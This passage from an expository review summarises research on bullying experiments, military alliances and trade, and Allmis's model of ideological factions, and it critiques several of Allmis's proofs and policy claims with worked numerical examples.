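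Groups also moved from universal friendship to bullying more often than the reverse. Of the 206 groups in which all four players were friends at some point, 29 ended in bullying. Only 5 of the 207 groups that reached the standard form of bullying went back to universal friendship. Bullying became more common in later rounds, so the students did not learn to avoid it with experience.

The choice of victim depended heavily on who was attacked first. In the 303 groups where anyone attacked, the first target became the final victim in 47.5 per cent of cases and the first attacker in 11.9 per cent. The other two players very rarely did. Neither hitting back quickly nor looking for friends late helped the first target. First targets who already had more friends than the attacker were less likely to become the final victim.

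First attackers finished with an average of 69.7 points, lower than the 76.6 for the two bystanders, who could wait to see which side to join. Dong and colleagues suggest that the first attack works as a signal that helps the others agree on a victim, and that the first attacker bears most of the risk.

The experiment shows that bullying can arise among strangers with equal resources and no history of conflict. The students played anonymously and had new partners every round, so victims had little chance to take revenge and bullies had no reputation to protect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would bully in other settings.

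### Why military alliances need trade

Real countries seldom divide into camps like those in Hiller's model. The United States, for example, is allied with both India and Pakistan. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, looked at 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. None of these wars was between two groups of three or more countries in which every country was allied with all the others in its group. Hiller replies that his approach also allows conflicts between partly allied groups if alliances are costly and countries can be neutral.

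Jackson and Nei ask whether any network of alliances can keep the peace. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so a γ above 1 favours defence. A network is stable if it meets three conditions:

- no country is open to a successful attack;
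- no new alliance between two countries would make a successful attack possible;
- no country could drop an alliance and remain safe, since alliances cost something to maintain.

Without trade, no network with any alliances meets all three conditions. Suppose five equally strong countries form a ring, each allied with its two neighbours. If countries 3 and 5 form a new alliance, country 3 can lead countries 2, 4 and 5 against country 1, whose only allies (2 and 5) have joined the attack. Country 1 is safe only if γ is at least 4, but then it would be safe even without allies, so it would drop them.

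Jackson and Nei prove that the same conflict between safety and economy arises with three or more countries, however strength is distributed. The only network that can be stable has no alliances, and it is stable only if every country can hold off any two others on its own. Nuclear weapons could make that possible if every country had them, but they can't explain why so many countries without them have allies and live in peace.

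Trade changes this in two ways. Countries keep allies as trading partners even when they don't need them for defence, so each has more defenders. And a country that conquers a trading partner loses the trade. Suppose all countries are equally strong and trade makes it worthwhile for each to have d allies. If no two countries have more than k allies in common, the network is stable, however rich the spoils of war, when

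γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − k − 1)

With ten allies each and at most two in common, γ has to be at least 1.57. If the lost trade is worth at least as much as an attacker's share of the spoils, partners never attack each other. A γ of 1.22 is then enough, even if the countries form closed blocs.

History since 1950 roughly fits this account.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
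| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

World exports grew from 7 per cent of output in 1950 to 25 per cent in 2012. The fall in wars per pair of countries overstates the decline in war, because the number of countries rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003 and most of the new pairs are far apart. Wars per country still fell by two-thirds. But exports had already reached 12 per cent of output in 1913, about the same share as in 1973, and the First World War began in 1914. Jackson and Nei answer that trade links were not yet strong enough to prevent it, and they acknowledge that incomes, technology and the number of democracies also changed after 1950.

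They also compared pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other from 1950 to 2000. Pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. Since war disrupts trade, they also ran the comparison counting only the first year of each war. The estimated effect shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for repeated observations of the same pair. The evidence that trade prevents wars from starting is therefore weaker than the evidence that countries at war trade less.

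## Ideological factions that choose allies, disputes and effort

In Hiller's model, players choose their friends and enemies but not how hard to fight. *Cohesion, Ideology, and Tolerance* (Allmis, 2024) lets them choose both. The players are political factions with different ideologies, such as the wings of a party or rival campaign groups. Each faction wants to beat its opponents and to look united, and it looks less united if its allies are friendly with its opponents. Allmis cites Greene and Haber (2015), who found that parties that seem divided get fewer votes.

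### Tolerance, effort and strength

Each faction has a fixed position between 0 and 1, which might run from far left to far right. It chooses a range of positions to tolerate, from L to H. Two factions are allies if each lies within the other's range, and otherwise they are in dispute. A faction at position θ pays a cost for its tolerance of

τ × [(θ − L)² + (H − θ)²]

where τ measures how stubborn factions are. A faction at 0.5 that tolerates everything from 0.3 to 0.9 pays 0.2τ. Allmis thinks of this cost as lost reputation among supporters, who mostly notice a faction's most distant allies. The range doesn't have to be symmetrical, so a faction may accept distant allies on its left and reject close neighbours on its right.

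Each faction also chooses a single level of effort, x, at a cost of c per unit. Effort strengthens its links with its allies, but it can't aim the effort at one ally in particular. The weight of the link between allies i and j is

gᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ / (total effort of all factions allied with i or j, including i and j)

Allmis adapts this rule from *Social Interactions and Spillovers* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2010), which uses the example of parents at school events. Each parent decides how many evenings to attend and talks to whoever is there. Two parents meet more often if both attend many evenings, and less often if many other parents do too. In Allmis's model, however, factions can refuse to meet some of the others.

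A faction's strength, s, is the sum of the weights of its links, including a link to itself. Suppose its allies are all allied with each other and with nobody else, which makes them a clique. If X is the clique's total effort, every link inside it has the weight xᵢxⱼ/X. Adding these up over all members j gives

sᵢ = xᵢ × (sum of all xⱼ)/X = xᵢ

In a clique, a faction's strength equals its own effort, because it gains as much from its allies as it loses by spreading its effort among them. Where alliances overlap, strength is lower than effort. If four factions each make an effort of 1 and form a chain, with each allied only to those next to it, the two in the middle have a strength of 0.92 and the two at the ends have 0.83.

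### Cohesion and the payoff

In Allmis's model, a faction's cohesion against an opponent is the number of its allies that also oppose that opponent. If faction i has three allies and one of them is also allied with j, then i's cohesion against j is 2. The printed formula would also count the faction as its own ally, but Allmis's maximum of n − 2 for n factions excludes it. Esteban and Ray used "cohesion" in a different sense.

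Writing h for cohesion, i's gain from a dispute with j is

sᵢʳ/(sᵢʳ + sⱼʳ) − ½ + β·hᵢⱼ^α

The first part is the ratio form, with decisiveness r (Allmis's φ) between 0 and 1. Subtracting one half means a dispute between equally strong factions gives neither a gain before the benefit of cohesion is added. The number β measures how much cohesion matters, and α determines whether each additional ally on the right side counts for more or less than the one before. A faction's payoff is the sum of these gains over all its disputes, minus cx and the cost of tolerance.

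A faction can use its full strength in every dispute it has. This assumption might suit a campaign group whose reputation follows it from one argument to the next, but not an army, which has to be divided between fronts.

### Why close neighbours can be opponents

Suppose six factions, A to F, are at positions 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.8 and 1, and form two cliques: A, B and C against D, E and F. C and D are only 0.1 apart but oppose each other, while C is allied with A, which is 0.45 away.

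C might consider an alliance with D. With α = 1, C now has three disputes with a cohesion of 2 in each, worth 6β in total. If C and D became allies and kept their other allies, C would have disputes only with E and F. Its cohesion in each would still be 2, because D is allied with both E and F and so doesn't count, and its total benefit from cohesion would fall to 4β. Tolerating D would reduce C's payoff by only 0.01τ, and C could save some effort by having one fewer opponent, but when β is high enough, the lost benefit from cohesion outweighs the effort saved.

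C's existing allies would lose as well. A's cohesion against D would drop from 2 to 1, since C would no longer oppose D.

Allmis defines the effectiveness of cohesion, δ, as the smallest gain from adding one more ally who opposes the same opponent. He finds three kinds of society:

- When δ is high, there are two cliques, and at least one contains factions with very different ideologies.
- When δ is moderate, there are more than two cliques, each smaller and more uniform.
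- When δ is low, alliances overlap, so that some opponents have allies in common.

The first two patterns are structurally balanced, as in Hiller's model. Allmis suggests that his model could explain why the Italian Christian Democrats split up in the early 1990s while the Republican Party in the United States has held together. He uses the two parties as illustrations and doesn't measure tolerance or cohesion in either.

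### Why extremists attract allies

Allying with an extremist faction has a serious downside for most factions because its ideology is far from theirs. But an extremist also has many opponents, which makes it useful to the factions close to it.

If five factions sit at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each is allied only with its immediate neighbours, the faction at 0.25 opposes those at 0.75 and 1. Its extremist ally at 0 also opposes both, and so adds 2 to the cohesion of the faction at 0.25. Its moderate ally at 0.5 is equally far away but adds only 1, because it is allied with the faction at 0.75.

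According to Allmis, this is why moderates sometimes rally behind an extreme candidate: the alliance clearly separates them from the other side. He also finds that when alliances overlap and cohesion becomes more valuable, extremists gain allies, have fewer disputes and make less effort. Society as a whole becomes more divided at the same time, so how much the extremists fight is, on its own, a misleading measure of division.

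Genicot (2021), in *Tolerance and Compromise in Social Networks*, reaches a different view of intolerant people by treating tolerance as a fixed trait. People in her model can still change their behaviour to be accepted. Suppose two people have ideals of 0.2 and 0.8, and each tolerates behaviour up to 0.5 from their own ideal. Their ideals are 0.6 apart, so they won't be friends if both follow them. They won't compromise for each other either, because each would do only just enough to be accepted, and the friendship would then be worth too little to the other.

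Suppose a third person then joins at 0.5 and tolerates a distance of only 0.1. To be friends with this person, the other two have to move to 0.4 and 0.6, which also brings them close enough to accept each other. In Genicot's example, this works if compromise lowers a person's payoff by no more than 1.5 per unit of distance. An intolerant moderate can therefore bring people together, while intolerant extremists make behaviour more polarized than people's ideals.

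In an extension, Allmis considers extremists who are more or less stubborn than moderates. If extremists are more stubborn, his results stay much the same, although he expects cliques to form more easily. If they are more flexible, the two extremes may ally against everyone in between.

### Measuring the intensity of disputes

Allmis measures polarization by dispute intensity. He multiplies the strengths of each pair of factions in dispute and adds up the products, counting every dispute twice, once in each direction. Intensity can rise because there are more disputes (the extensive margin) or because the factions in them are stronger (the intensive margin). Unlike Esteban and Ray's measure of polarization, his depends on how much effort the factions make.

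Four factions are enough to show how the measure behaves. We set c = r = 1 and hold the alliances fixed. Every pattern below consists of cliques, counting a lone faction as a clique of one, so strength equals effort. Cohesion doesn't depend on effort, so we can ignore it for now.

If all four factions are isolated, each has three disputes. When every faction exerts effort x, one more unit of effort raises a faction's gain from each dispute by 1/(4x). The best effort satisfies 3/(4x) = 1, so x = 0.75. If the factions form two pairs, each has two disputes and x = 0.5.

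With three factions against one, let each of the three spend x and the loner spend y. The conditions are

each of the three: y/(x + y)² = 1

the loner: 3x/(x + y)² = 1

Both hold only if y = 3x, which gives x = 0.1875 and y = 0.5625.

| Alliances | Disputes | Effort of each faction | Total effort | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All isolated | 6 | 0.75 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
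| Three against one | 3 | 0.19 (the three), 0.56 (the loner) | 1.125 | 0.63 |

For two pairs, for instance, each of the four disputes contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and counting each twice gives 2.

Allmis proves that factions with more allies make less effort, as in the last row. He gives two reasons, which are that these factions have fewer disputes and that their allies add to their strength. Only the first applies here, since allies in a clique add no net strength.

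The loner does surprisingly well because its effort counts in three disputes at once, which gives it a reason to spend three times as much as each opponent. It therefore wins each dispute 75 per cent of the time. Leaving cohesion aside, its payoff is 3 × 0.25 − 0.5625 = 0.19, while each of the three opponents gets −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.44. In Hiller's model, one group facing three allies does very badly, but here the larger camp benefits only through cohesion. With α = 1, each of its members gets 2β from cohesion and does better than the loner when β is above about 0.31, before subtracting the cost of tolerance.

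### Is high intensity a loss?

A society with a lower dispute intensity isn't necessarily better off. In any dispute, what one side gains from being stronger is exactly what the other side loses. When we add up everyone's payoffs, these gains cancel, which leaves

total payoff = benefits of cohesion − cost of effort − cost of tolerance

Intensity doesn't appear in this sum. With α = 1 and before the cost of tolerance, the totals for the four factions are as follows.

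| Alliances | Intensity | Total payoff | Total payoff if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All isolated | 6.75 | −3 | −3 |
| Two pairs | 2 | 8β − 2 | 2 |
| Three against one | 0.63 | 6β − 1.125 | 1.875 |
| All allied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is 0.5, two allied pairs have the highest total payoff, and three factions against one have a higher total than a society with no disputes. Two pairs rank first even though their intensity is over three times that of three against one. If the factions are at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the cost of tolerance strengthens this ranking, because it is 0.16τ for two pairs of neighbours, 1.68τ if the first three ally against the fourth, and 3.36τ if all four are allied, so that there are no disputes.

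This doesn't show that political disputes are good for society. The model assumes that the benefits one faction gets from cohesion take nothing from the others. If a united faction attracts voters or donors, it probably takes many of them from its rivals, and those gains should then cancel out too. Only the costs of effort and tolerance would remain, and the total payoff would be higher with no disputes than with two pairs unless tolerance were very costly. The model also leaves out everyone outside the factions, including people affected by a deadlocked parliament. So we can't use the total payoff to measure social welfare either, but it does show that intensity doesn't measure the factions' own losses.

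Intensity also depends heavily on the number of factions. By the same method as before, two cliques with a and b members, where n = a + b, have

total effort = 2(ab/n)²

intensity = 2(ab/n)⁴

Going from two factions against two to four against four raises total effort from 2 to 8 and intensity from 2 to 32. The larger society has four times as many disputes, and the product of the strengths in each is four times as large. But each faction's effort only doubles. We would therefore learn little from comparing the intensity of a country with four factions and one with eight unless we adjusted for the number of factions.

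### When cohesion matters more

Suppose supporters start to care more about unity, so that β rises. Allmis finds that the effect on intensity depends on the kind of society. If alliances overlap, intensity goes up. If society already consists of cliques, it goes down. (His Proposition 3 as printed attaches the cliques to the case δ* > δ, but this is a slip. Both its proof and the preceding proposition have cliques when δ is at or above the threshold δ*.)

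The six factions show why intensity could rise. If β is low, C and D might be allies, which connects the two sides. When β increases, each gains more from being fully on its own side, so they end their alliance and the number of disputes rises from eight to nine. Factions with more opponents also tend to make more effort.

Allmis argues that in a society of cliques, the largest clique grows as β rises, so its members have fewer opponents and make less effort. For example, intensity falls from 2 to 0.63 when two pairs become three against one. He concludes that small extremist groups may be a "necessary evil", because a policy that made cohesion less valuable could tempt moderates to leave the large clique for an extreme one.

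The proof for cliques has a gap. Allmis shows that the largest clique can't shrink and infers that there must be fewer disputes. But if ten factions moved from two cliques of five to cliques of six, two and two, the largest clique would grow and the number of disputes would still rise from 25 to 28. Allmis would need to show that this can't happen when β rises, and he accepts elsewhere that extremists may lose allies as another clique grows.

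Allmis's result for overlapping alliances is also hard to reconcile with his claim that more flexible societies, those with a lower τ, always have less intense disputes. The gains from strength and the cost of effort are bounded, so they hardly matter when β and τ are both large. Factions then choose their allies by weighing cohesion against tolerance, and only the ratio of β to τ affects who allies with whom. Doubling β therefore has the same effect as halving τ. Yet Allmis claims that, in an overlapping society, doubling β raises intensity and halving τ lowers it. At most one of these claims can be right for such a society.

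### When effort costs more

A government might also try to calm disputes by raising the cost of effort, c, for example by limiting campaign spending or contact between groups. Allmis finds that total effort always falls when c rises, but that intensity sometimes increases. He argues that costlier effort makes factions more alike in strength, so they rely more on cohesion.

| Cost of effort at the start | Alliances at the start | Effect of a higher cost on intensity |
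|---|---|---|
| Low | Overlapping a lot | Falls, because lower effort matters most |
| Intermediate | Overlapping a little | Rises, because there are more disputes |
| High | Cliques | Falls, because effort drops and cliques grow |

The middle row is the basis for the policy advice in the paper's abstract, that subsidizing connections reduces polarization in a society close to splitting into cliques.

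However, the middle row can't occur with the ratio form, which Allmis says he uses for these results. Suppose c doubles and every faction halves its effort. All strengths fall by half, so their ratios and every faction's chance of winning stay the same. Each faction's spending, cx, is also unchanged, and cohesion and tolerance don't depend on c. Every possible set of alliances therefore gives each faction the same payoff as before, so no faction has a reason to change allies.

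With two pairs, for example, raising c from 1 to 2 lowers each faction's effort from 0.5 to 0.25 and intensity from 2 to 0.5. But the four factions still spend 2 in total and win half the time, so none of them is better or worse off. A subsidy that cut c from 1 to 0.5 would raise intensity to 8. With the ratio form, a subsidy always makes disputes more intense.

Allmis's proof relies on strengths converging as effort becomes very costly. The strengths all shrink towards zero, but a faction that was three times as strong as its rival remains so. His argument needs a success function in which small efforts make little difference. The difference form has this property, and Allmis allows it, but it violates his assumption that each extra unit of strength adds less than the one before. A ratio form with a head start, like the one Yu proposed, would satisfy both requirements. As efforts shrank,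 the head starts would matter more and the factions would become more equal. The policy advice might then hold under some conditions, but these would still have to be worked out.

### Which outcomes are stable?

Allmis looks for a bilateral equilibrium, an idea he takes from Goyal and Vega-Redondo's *Structural holes in social networks* (2005). A set of choices is a bilateral equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own choices, and no two players can change theirs together so that one gains and the other doesn't lose. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, players choose only their links, and letting pairs act together makes sense there because a link needs both sides to agree.

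Allmis's factions also choose their efforts, and under the full definition no society of cliques is an equilibrium, because two opponents can always gain from a small joint cut in effort. Suppose two opponents in the example with two pairs both cut their effort from 0.5 to 0.4. They remain equal to each other, and each does slightly worse against its other opponent. Leaving cohesion aside, each one's payoff rises from −0.5 to about −0.46.

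The problem doesn't arise in the proofs, because each faction chooses its effort alone. This seems a reasonable way to read the model, because two factions can agree to be allies but opponents can't make a binding promise to fight less hard.

Even on this reading, there can be more than one equilibrium, although Allmis claims that there is only one. In the earlier example with six factions and α = 1, a faction with two allies has three opponents, and one with three allies has two opponents, so in either case its total cohesion across its disputes is at most 6. With any other number of allies, the total is at most 4.

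When the factions are split three against three, each has a total of 6. When C, D, E and F are together against A and B, those four have 6 each and A and B have 4 each. In both cases, if any two factions change their alliances, at least one of them loses cohesion, so neither split can break down when β is large enough.

Allmis argues that two equilibria could exist only if some faction were indifferent between two sets of allies, which is very unlikely when no two ideologies are the same distance apart. But a faction's options depend on what the others are doing. In the example, C prefers to stay with its current allies, whether they are A and B or D, E and F, so it isn't indifferent in either case.

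This matters for the policy results, which compare the equilibrium before and after a change in β or c. If a society can settle into any of several patterns, its history may determine which one, and a small change in β might have no effect or might move it to a very different pattern.

### No neutral factions

Everyone in the basic model is either an ally or an opponent. That is a strong assumption, since most pairs of groups in the Congo war were neutral. Allmis also considers a version in which starting a dispute has a cost. If the cost is low enough and there are very many factions, they still fight everyone they don't tolerate, and his results carry over. He points out, however, that this version may have no equilibrium, because a faction may want to build up its strength to deter attacks, but once nobody attacks, it would rather have saved the effort.

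Another limitation is that the model places factions on a single line. Two factions might agree on taxes but disagree about religion, and each could then find allies among the other's opponents on a different issue. A faction also bears a cost for its most distant ally but no further cost for closer allies on the same side, which favours broad alliances over scattered ones.

The model is still a useful account of why a faction might avoid a close neighbour, since that argument requires only that supporters dislike seeing a faction's allies mix with its opponents. The results about intensity need more work. Allmis circulated the paper, *Cohesion, Ideology, and Tolerance*, in July 2024, and in January 2026 RePEc, a database of economics papers, listed no later version.
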